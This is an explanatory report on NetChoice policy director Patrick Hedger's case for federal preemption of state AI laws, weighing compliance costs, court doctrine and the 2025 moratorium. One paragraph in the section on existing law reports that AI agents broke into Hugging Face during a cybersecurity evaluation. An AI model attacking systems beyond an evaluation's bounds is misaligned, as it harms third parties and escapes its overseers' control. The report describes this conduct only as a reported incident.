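# Patrick Hedger's case for federal preemption of state AI regulation

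## Patrick Hedger, NetChoice and the dispute over who regulates AI

Patrick Hedger is Director of Policy at NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies in Washington, D.C. Since May 2025, he has argued in press statements and filings to federal agencies that Congress should replace the growing number of state AI laws with one national standard. He argues that fifty sets of rules impose costs on everyone who builds AI, especially small firms. He also argues that regulating AI is a federal responsibility because AI products cross state lines and the federal government oversees interstate commerce.

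Opponents of preemption include both Republican state legislators and privacy groups. They answer that states acted because Congress had not. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Hedger previously worked for groups that campaign for limited government. As director of policy at the FreedomWorks Foundation, Hedger oversaw its work on regulatory reform, including a campaign for the 2017 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order repealing net neutrality rules, according to a profile by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Hedger then wrote on technology and telecommunications for the institute, and later became vice president of policy and executive director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. NetChoice hired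 Hedger in autumn 2024, and Axios' newsletter *Tech Policy* (2024) listed the move on 1 November.

Much of Hedger's earlier writing opposes antitrust action against large technology companies. "Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?", published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI, left alone, "could actually help small firms compete with tech giants." His case for preemption also appeals to the interests of small firms, but it objects to state legislatures rather than antitrust enforcers.

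### NetChoice, its members and their interest

Online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce backed NetChoice's launch in 2001. Since then, it has opposed many state laws. The timeline in NetChoice's *About Us* includes suits against Maine over minors' use of online services, six states over internet sales taxes, and Maryland over a digital tax that, in NetChoice's view, reached business far outside the state. NetChoice was therefore objecting to single states regulating the whole country's internet well before it took an interest in AI.

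In January 2026 NetChoice's members included Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, all of which train AI models, along with X, Snap, Netflix, Airbnb and the self-driving car company Waymo. NetChoice (2026) also called Elon Musk's company xAI a member in its 31 July comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Hedger signed.

The association lobbies and files lawsuits. In March NetChoice (2026) testified against an AI bill in Connecticut, SB 5, arguing that the state's consumer protection and privacy statutes already cover the risks. In July, before Colorado had written the rules for its new AI law, NetChoice (2026) sent the state's attorney general suggestions on definitions and compliance. The lawsuits mostly concern social media and usually rest on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Foster (2026) announced the latest on 13 November in *NetChoice Sues New York*. It challenges a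 law that requires social media sites to display warnings written by the state. The litigation menu on NetChoice's website lists 27 cases from 18 states.

NetChoice's court challenges have had mixed results. In February 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for NetChoice against a one-hour daily limit on social media for children under 16. In October a federal appeals court held that Florida's restrictions on minors' accounts survive First Amendment review.

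OpenAI, Meta and xAI have a clear commercial interest in preemption. They build the systems that state legislatures want to regulate, and they would no longer have to pay to comply with state requirements that Congress removed, or defend themselves in court over them. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress to block state AI rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes NetChoice, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Hedger's former employer, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

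That is a reason to check the argument but a poor reason to reject it, since anyone can look up or measure whether two state laws conflict, what it costs to obey both, and what the Constitution allows. Some people who don't advocate for the industry also accept part of the case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws was a bad idea, but wrote in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) that the development of the most capable models is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which ideally the federal government would mainly regulate.

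The interest does matter in the choice of evidence. When a House committee advanced a ban on state AI rules in 2025, NetChoice welcomed it and pointed to more than 1,000 state AI measures "introduced just in 2025". That figure counts measures introduced, not enacted. Bullock expected most such bills never to become law, and most of those that did to put no meaningful burden on developers.

NetChoice's members do not all want the same things. The July filing that Hedger signed carries a notice that its views "do not necessarily represent the views of all NetChoice members." Dataconomy reported that three members, OpenAI, Snap and X, have endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors, while NetChoice opposes it. The split bears on preemption because the White House offered Congress a trade in June 2026. The administration would back the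 same bill, along with federal age verification, in return for a block on state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). The trade would have given NetChoice the preemption it wants along with a law it has fought.

### The state laws in dispute

Several state laws come up often in this dispute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to publish safety disclosures and report incidents, according to *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), an overview from the centrist policy group Center Forward. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to assess and document risk from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster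 notes in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, instead required reasonable care to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which centers on notice to the people affected.

### Preemption, moratorium and the dormant Commerce Clause

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. When Congress writes the displacement into a statute, it is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but leaves in place state rules on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning.

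Preemption is implied when the statute has no such clause but a court infers the same effect, either because nobody could obey both laws at once or because federal rules leave no room for state ones in that field. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act in the second way. States lost the power to regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants, though Bullock points out that many other state laws about those plants survived. Even a dense federal scheme, then, seldom displaces all state law on a technology.

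In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them. The House of Representatives passed one in May 2025 that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI, and it included no federal rules. Legally, it was express preemption with an end date. Under a national standard, Congress would replace the state laws with common federal rules.

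The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long read that grant as a limit on the states even when Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan ban that kept out-of-state wineries from shipping to customers in the state while in-state wineries could. NetChoice had joined a brief on the winning side. The AI laws are harder to challenge than the wine ban because SB 53 treats developers in Texas and California alike. A challenger could not point to favoritism toward local firms and would have to prove an undue burden.

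### Who can displace a state AI law

Participants in the debate tend to conflate what Congress may do, what courts would do if Congress did nothing, and what a president or an agency can do alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which, among other things, set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws. NetChoice, for example, praised the order and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce." That may well be right about Congress, but it does not support an executive order, which is not a law passed by Congress.

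There is little dispute that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws. AI services are interstate commerce on almost any reading, and a valid federal statute overrides a state one. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and has opposed every federal attempt so far, told the December panel that Keith covered that "the role of Congress is to lead on this issue". Butler wants a federal law that matches the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The dispute is over how much state law Congress should displace, what should replace it, and whether a bill can get enough votes. By Bullock's count, Republicans would have needed seven Democratic senators in late 2025 to get an ordinary bill past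 a filibuster.

Courts can act sooner, but they rule on one law at a time. In the early decades of electric power, for example, they struck down state rules on its sale across state lines. Congress responded in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which divided regulation between the federal government and the states.

The closest parallel in AI so far is the fight over Colorado's 2024 Act. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block it on four constitutional theories. The first, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, was a First Amendment claim that the law would force xAI to change its Grok model's answers to users. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the Act violated equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado's attorney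 general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court order blocked it three days later, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

It was a real but narrow win for the challengers. Colorado rewrote the law before any court had decided the constitutional questions, so the challenge set no precedent. Even a ruling that Colorado's definition of discrimination violates equal protection would not affect a California law about safety reports.

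A president cannot nullify a state statute by executive order alone. That takes an act of Congress or a court decision, according to Center Forward. A federal agency can also override state law if Congress has given it that power. Whether the FTC has that power came into dispute on 1 July 2026, when the commission proposed a policy statement under which its old statute against deceptive business practices would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

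Hedger made much the same argument in a filing on the same day. Hedger argued that the FTC's statute has no express preemption clause and that the commission "cannot manufacture legal authority by simple decree." A state attorney general could still sue a firm that relied on the policy statement. Hedger wants a statute instead, and asked the FTC to recommend one to Congress. A similar claim of agency authority failed earlier in Hedger's career. In the 2017 order that FreedomWorks campaigned for, the FCC also claimed to override state net neutrality laws, but a federal appeals court struck down that part in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the agency had shown no authority for it.

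### Federal moves, May 2025 to December 2026

- 22 May 2025: The House passes a budget bill that contains the ten-year moratorium.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium, by then down to five years, from the bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 26 September 2025: The White House science office asks the public about regulatory reform on AI; Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*, replies for NetChoice a month later.
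- 19 November 2025: Republicans in Congress try again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports, this time through the annual defense bill.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- 20 March 2026: The White House sends Congress a legislative framework that calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- 24 April 2026: The Justice Department joins xAI's suit against Colorado.
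- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- 10 June 2026: News breaks of the White House offer to trade online safety bills for preemption.
- 1 July 2026: The FTC votes 2–0 to seek comment on its proposed policy statement.
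- 19 November 2026: Trahan calls for "floor preemption" in the pair's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), so that stricter state laws would survive.
- December 2026: The outgoing Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and a Democratic House takes up the question in January.

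## The argument that differing state laws burden developers and interstate commerce

Hedger's argument about state AI laws follows one he had already made about privacy. In March 2025, two months before the House passed its moratorium, he signed NetChoice's *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), a filing to the White House science office. Hedger wrote that AI runs on data, and that the rules on what companies may do with data depend on the answer to the question "Where are you located?" He argued that businesses had to track several state standards that sometimes contradicted each other, often with the help of specialized lawyers, and that the cost burdened large firms but start-ups even more. Consumers' rights, he added, also changed from one state to the next.

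His remedy was a federal privacy bill that NetChoice had drafted. Under it, people could see their data, ask companies to delete it and opt out of its sale to third parties. Companies would have to give notice of breaches of sensitive information. The FTC would enforce the rules against businesses, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. A preemption clause would displace state privacy laws. Unlike the 2025 AI moratorium, the draft would set a full national standard, and it keeps a role for state officials.

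The privacy precedent also weakens Hedger's argument somewhat. His colleague Amy Bos wrote in NetChoice's *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (2025) that more than 18 states had comprehensive privacy laws by September 2025, and Congress had still not passed a federal one. Yet in the March filing Hedger calls America's technology sector "the most dynamic in the world". The industry might have grown faster under a single privacy law, but the country kept its lead despite the patchwork of state laws.

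### The argument step by step

The AI version has six steps. Most of them appear in Hedger's own filings, and Bos supplies the rest.

1. AI products cross state lines. Bos, writing to the Justice Department for NetChoice, describes AI systems as built to work across jurisdictions.
2. State rules multiply and differ. In the July 2026 filing to the FTC for NetChoice, Hedger describes a growing patchwork of state laws "of varying aims and scopes."
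3. A firm must therefore follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or build separate versions. This is Bos's point. A company that won't apply the strictest rule nationwide needs costly systems to work out where each user is.
4. The cost falls hardest on small firms. Hedger wrote this about privacy laws in March 2025 and repeated the passage almost word for word that October, in NetChoice's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
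5. The loss helps China. In the October filing Hedger wrote that a patchwork of AI laws "hands a significant advantage to our global rivals", and he named China as the rival closing the gap.
6. Congress should therefore set one rule. In July 2026 Hedger asked the FTC to recommend a federal standard to Congress, with an express preemption clause.

Few people in this debate deny that AI products cross state lines. Hedger's claim about China has the least support. He cites assessments that Chinese models are catching up, but neither he nor anyone else at NetChoice has estimated how much state laws slow American developers, and in the same filing he also blames antitrust suits, merger paperwork and export rules. Some state laws can also cover Chinese companies. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, according to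 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A Chinese lab that serves only its home market would avoid them, so American firms could face some disadvantage.

### The bill count and the cost figures

NetChoice's *Congress*, an article urging lawmakers to pause state AI rules, reports that states introduced over 1,100 AI bills in 2025. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted roughly 100 measures that year, about one for every eleven bills introduced.

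Even among the laws that states have enacted, most put little burden on developers. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research. Only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers. Companies still have to pay someone to monitor a thousand bills in case one passes, but this is a much smaller burden than complying with that many laws.

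The same NetChoice article calls the cost of state rules an "interstate innovation tax" and tries to measure it. The article names no author, so its figures are NetChoice's, not Hedger's. It quotes a post that President Trump made on 18 November 2025 and describes it as from "this week," so the article dates from when Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the defense bill.

The argument's largest figure is a projected national loss of 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030, which the US Chamber of Commerce extrapolated from an analysis of Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, separately projects that Colorado alone would lose 40,000 jobs. Both forecasts are about a law that never took effect, because Colorado replaced it weeks before its start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

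A deeper problem with the national forecast is that it assumes every state adopts Colorado's rules, which would leave no patchwork of differing laws. The Chamber therefore estimated the cost of a strict law, which would be about the same if Congress had passed it.

Two survey figures in the article are more relevant to the claimed burden. According to these figures, 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state laws, and a third of owners say they would cut back on AI or stop using it. NetChoice attributes the figures only to "research". They measure worry and stated intentions, which firms can report without ever having dealt with a state AI law.

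The rest of the evidence comes from Europe. In a survey by ACT, a trade group for app makers, small technology firms in the EU and UK each estimated that regulatory delays cost them between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. In the October filing for NetChoice, Hedger adds that compliance makes up 45% of European start-ups' technology costs and that nearly two-thirds of them are delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. Those two figures come from a study by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company belongs to NetChoice. Both are self-reported, and the 45%, as Hedger presents it, covers all compliance, not just compliance with AI rules.

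The EU's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so any harm it has done to European start-ups did not come from a patchwork of differing laws. If the European figures show such harm, they are evidence that a badly written national standard could hurt American start-ups too.

The claim that small firms suffer most has better support. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites a study which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law passed, compared with less than 5% for large companies. That is again the effect of one law. But if each new law brings a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's review or a new set of forms, a small firm that operates in twenty states could pay it twenty times, and the gap would widen. This is the most plausible form of Hedger's claim, though whether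 it holds for AI depends on which firms the state laws cover.

### Which laws reach a start-up and which reach a frontier lab

A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue might sell employers a tool for ranking job applicants, using a model licensed from a lab with revenue above $500 million.

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only a handful of models had passed that threshold by mid-2026, though Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The start-up has not trained a model above the threshold, so none of the three laws applies to it.

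Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans and several other matters. It has no revenue threshold, so it can reach start-ups. It uses "developer" more broadly than most people in this debate. A company that sells a hiring tool counts as a developer even if another company trained the model inside it, and the employer that uses the tool is the deployer. From January 2027, a start-up that sells such a tool will have to keep records for three years and tell its customers what the tool is for, what kinds of data went into training it and where it is known to fail. The employer will have to notify applicants, explain a rejection within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

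| State law | Does it reach the start-up? | Does it reach the frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, with 15 days to report a safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, with 72 hours to report |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, with 72 hours to report and yearly audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Only if it offers its model for decisions such as hiring |

The overlap therefore affects the company with the most lawyers. Colorado's requirements for the start-up are fairly modest. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, though, the office must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The legislature budgeted $46,190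 for the first year of the work, enough for less than half of one employee.

Hedger's worry about small firms would become serious if many states wrote their own versions of Colorado's law, each with different notice requirements and a different list of covered decisions. Some local variation already exists, such as New York City's ordinance requiring bias audits of hiring tools.

Bos tried to make this case in NetChoice's September filing with the example of a single hiring tool subject to three different regimes in Colorado, New York and New Jersey. But she described New York's RAISE Act as an AI employment law that requires bias audits. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* governs frontier models and their developers. New York City's bias-audit ordinance would have been a better example. The mistake matters because NetChoice submitted the filing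 to tell the Justice Department which state laws to act against.

### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

A lab with a serious safety incident has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Illinois allows only 24 hours. These laws don't conflict in the strict sense, which would mean that one requires what another forbids. A lab that files everywhere by the earliest deadline complies with all of them, and a developer can commission the yearly audit Illinois requires without breaking California law.

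States have also deliberately copied each other. California's law served as a model for the Illinois act. New York's bill originally covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, but lawmakers dropped that test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. Developers still face the cost of separate filings, separate agencies and an extra audit. A company with $500 million in revenue can probably absorb that, although a uniform federal form would spare it some unnecessary work.

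Complying with a single state's law can still cost enough to drive a firm out of that state, even when no other state's law conflicts with it. Bos's best example is Bluesky, a small social media platform, which blocked all users in Mississippi in August 2025 because it could not afford the age checks that the state required.

Hedger gives a much stronger example of conflict in the July 2026 filing for NetChoice. He imagines two state attorneys general with opposite political views, both enforcing AI laws with subjective standards. "Compliance in one jurisdiction could easily trigger liability in another," he writes, and no amount of spending on compliance would help, so the only safe choice would be to leave the market.

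Hedger's example is Colorado's 2024 act. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but exempted systems that widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Hedger quotes the complaint in which xAI objected that Colorado had banned only the discrimination the state disagreed with.

The conflict would come from the duty to avoid discriminatory impact, not from the exemption alone, which allowed companies to favor diversity but did not require it. A start-up might find that its hiring tool rejects one group more often than another and adjust the scores to satisfy Colorado. An attorney general in another state could then treat the adjustment as deliberate discrimination by race or sex. The start-up could not satisfy both states with the same tool, even if it reported early or ran an extra audit.

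This is a problem in principle, but Colorado has replaced the law. The new law does not define algorithmic discrimination and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), eliminated the duty to prevent it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, eleven weeks before Hedger's filing, which does refer to Colorado's "previous" AI law. General civil rights statutes still apply to hiring tools in Colorado and elsewhere, and officials can still interpret them in opposite ways. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific rules would not resolve that conflict.

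### Why courts are unlikely to settle it

A company that challenged a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause would have to prove an undue burden, usually under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a court strikes down a law only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits. Judges have historically used the test against rules that obstruct transport, such as a state's requirement that trucks passing through have special equipment.

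*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand. As Perault and Ramaswamy explain, the Court emphasized that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, separate the operations that supplied California, or stop selling there. Compliance costs alone were not enough to defeat the law. Bos presents much the same options as proof of the burden on technology companies, so that part of NetChoice's argument starts from a weak position in court.

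The argument still has some support in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, where six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. Four of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed with the pork producers about the burden, citing a 9.2% increase in production costs and effects on farmers who might never sell in California.

Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that AI developers have fewer ways to avoid a state's law than pig farmers do. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot reliably keep it out of New York, even with a license that forbids its use there. The distinction is fair, but a judge would still have to weigh the cost of safety reports against the value of preventing a catastrophe, and few judges will want to call the cost clearly excessive.

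Congress does not have to meet that test. It can decide that a single rule is more efficient and write it into a statute. Such a statute also makes state laws much easier to challenge in court, as NetChoice has seen. In July 2024, a federal court in Georgia blocked a state law on online marketplaces at NetChoice's request, partly because Congress had already passed an act on the subject with a preemption clause.

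According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors in that field. A moratorium without federal rules is therefore more open to legal challenge on this ground than a national standard.

### States as testing grounds

The main argument for letting states regulate AI is that nobody yet knows which rules work. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) objects that the 2025 moratorium would have ended the states' role as testing grounds for new law. Colorado's legislature, for example, passed the country's broadest AI act, then delayed it and replaced it before anyone had to comply. In the meantime, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas narrowed its own version. If Congress had passed Colorado's law first, the whole country would have had to wait for Congress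 to fix it.

NetChoice replies that a large state's experiments affect people outside its borders. Bos complains that companies apply the strictest law nationwide, which lets one state, often California, regulate the entire internet. The history of the frontier laws partly supports this. California wrote the first, New York and Illinois followed its design, and together the three laws cover practically every major developer. Voters in Ohio or Texas had no say in these laws. Similarity among state laws weakens the complaint that they conflict, but it strengthens this complaint about self-government.

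Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress handled earlier technologies and found that differences between state laws were seldom enough on their own to lead it to preempt them. The industry also had to be a national market in which the savings from a single rule outweighed the benefits of local choice. Congress usually acted after conflicting laws had begun to multiply but before states had become committed to them, and it usually replaced them with a federal rule.

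Hedger's clearest example is car emissions rules. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers accepted this as an exception. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. In 1967, Congress overrode state rules and let only California seek a waiver.

A single state's law can also lead Congress to preempt. Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month in 2016 when President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that displaced it. But about half the states were considering similar proposals, experts broadly agreed that the foods posed no additional risk, and many people believed the labels would confuse shoppers. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that an outlier state justifies preemption when its rule is flawed and likely to become the national one.

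In September 2025 they thought conflicting state laws on model development were a plausible threat that had not yet materialized. They still considered the case for federal authority strongest there, because training large models is a national business that calls for expertise in national security. They would leave most uses of AI, such as mortgage screening, largely to the states. They also warned supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

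California's governor signed the first frontier law that autumn. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, and the three laws closely resemble each other. By the Carnegie criteria, the market is national, but state laws have barely begun to conflict. Illinois's audit requirement is the most likely source of conflict. If other states require audits with different standards or different rules on who may conduct them, a lab could have to pay for several reviews of the same model.

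## What Hedger wants Congress to enact

At the start of 2025, Hedger was not yet asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. His January article for NetChoice, *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, reviews the final report of a bipartisan House task force on AI. Hedger liked that the task force preferred narrow rules against specific harms, which existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would enforce in their own fields. He also welcomed its rejection of a new AI agency, which he thought would be a "bureaucratic nightmare." The article mentions preemption only in a passage on privacy, where Hedger noted that the task force had not settled how much state law a federal standard should displace.

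In March, Hedger sent the White House six recommendations, including settling antitrust cases against the largest technology companies and restoring tax breaks for research. He asked for preemption only in privacy law.

In May, Hedger went further. In a NetChoice press release, he applauded a moratorium on state AI rules that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had just proposed. He added that the 119th Congress, which sits until January 2027, should "ultimately" pass AI legislation based on the task force's principles, so states would have to stop regulating before federal rules were in place.

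### Permissionless innovation and regulatory humility

Hedger describes the federal policy he wants most fully in the March filing. He starts from permissionless innovation, a principle he takes from Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Under this principle, new technology is allowed unless someone makes "a compelling case" that it will seriously harm society, and lawmakers deal with other problems as they appear.

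Hedger also calls for what he terms "regulatory humility," meaning that regulators should not try to predict every way people could misuse a technology. If problems develop, he wants targeted, incremental rules for particular sectors. He doubts that there would be a car industry if the Ford Model T had been subject to all of today's car regulations.

The comparison with cars works best for harms that start small and can be undone. Car accidents happened one at a time, so lawmakers could learn from them before requiring seat belts. The comparison is weaker for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the first attack might kill thousands. Hedger's principle allows for this by making an exception for serious harm. But the companies that train the models hold most of the evidence needed to make a compelling case. Without some duty to disclose it, a legislature would struggle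 to show that the exception applies.

### Whether existing law is enough

Hedger says the idea that AI is an unregulated "wild west" is a fiction that serves those who want more government control. He wrote in the March filing that "our current legal structures can effectively address high-risk AI failures," and listed the laws he meant.

| Law on Hedger's list | What it covers | Closest thing to a safety assessment or incident report |
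|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Security assessments and notice of data breaches |
| FDA rules | Medical products, including some software | Review of many devices before sale; reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Reports used in credit, hiring and housing | None; people can dispute errors |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Discrimination in lending | None; lenders must explain refusals |
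| FERPA | Students' education records | None |
| Civil Rights Act, Fair Housing Act, Americans with Disabilities Act | Discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing | None |
| FTC Act | Unfair and deceptive business practices | None; the FTC usually acts after the fact |
| Federal election law | Misinformation that keeps qualified voters from voting | None |
| State consumer protection and civil rights laws | Unfair business practices and discrimination | Varies by state |
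| Defamation and false light | Damage to a person's reputation, including from deepfakes | None; the victim sues |

The list is good evidence that AI is not exempt from the law. A bank that uses a discriminatory lending model breaks the same statute as a bank with a discriminatory loan officer. The list also helps Hedger's case against laws like Colorado's, which partly overlap with existing law.

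None of the federal statutes, however, requires a frontier developer to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe or to report when a model gets out of control. Health law comes closest, but its duties apply to patient data and medical products. A sectoral system regulates AI once someone uses it for a purpose such as diagnosis or lending, and a frontier model still in testing does not belong to any sector.

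This gap became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the evaluation group METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). Nobody had deployed the agents in medicine, lending or education. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," apparently referring to this case.

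Hedger could reply that hacking is already illegal, as he said of cyber theft in January 2025. California did sue OpenAI over the attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). But that was four months later, and officials can sue only over incidents they know about.

In the March filing, Hedger accepts that some uses of AI may need "targeted regulatory updates" and wants lawmakers to fill specific gaps. A federal duty to report dangerous incidents would fit that description. His claim that existing law is enough holds for most everyday uses of AI, but not for the development of frontier models.

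### The moratorium of 2025

The House version of the moratorium covered state laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Signers of a letter on Tennessee Republican Sen. Marsha Blackburn's website thought these exceptions would preserve "only a small fraction, if any" of the states' AI laws.

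The Senate changed the ban to apply only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund. The letter's signers warned that the wording also let the federal government take back broadband grants it had already promised those states, so a state could lose much more than its share of the new fund.

Negotiators later cut the moratorium from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for children's online safety, but the deal fell apart before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted for removal. When Republicans tried to revive the idea in the defense bill that November, Rep. Matsui (2025) and the other opponents who signed a letter to congressional leaders cited the vote as a clear message from both parties.

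The main objection to the moratorium was that it removed state rules and put nothing in their place. In NetChoice's *Senate*, a press statement from the days before the vote, Hedger's colleague Amy Bos argued that a temporary pause "gives Congress the room to develop clear, consistent and nationwide policies." In NetChoice's earlier *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, another colleague, Zach Lilly, had pointed to the task force's report as the roadmap for those policies. He wanted them to protect people against "real harm, not hypothetical fears."

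The moratorium did not commit Congress to passing a federal law or set a deadline for one, which weakens Bos's reply. It would have blocked the states' AI rules for the full period even if Congress failed to act, as it has on privacy. It would also have removed one of the few pressures on Congress to act, since companies that no longer faced state laws would have had less reason to ask for a federal one.

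The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois passed after the vote also count against the pause. The 2026 federal draft borrows heavily from all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). With a moratorium in force, Congress would have had far less to copy.

### The White House framework and the child-safety trade

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for the single, light-touch federal standard that Hedger wanted. In NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, he credited the internet's growth to "a light-touch regulatory environment, not 50 different confusing and conflicting regulatory regimes."

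Hedger had one reservation, about the framework's proposal for age assurance, or checks on users' ages. He said that "the devil is in the details" and warned against ID mandates, which he considers a threat to privacy and an unconstitutional barrier to lawful speech. He told Congress to learn from NetChoice's lawsuits in Arkansas, California and Ohio.

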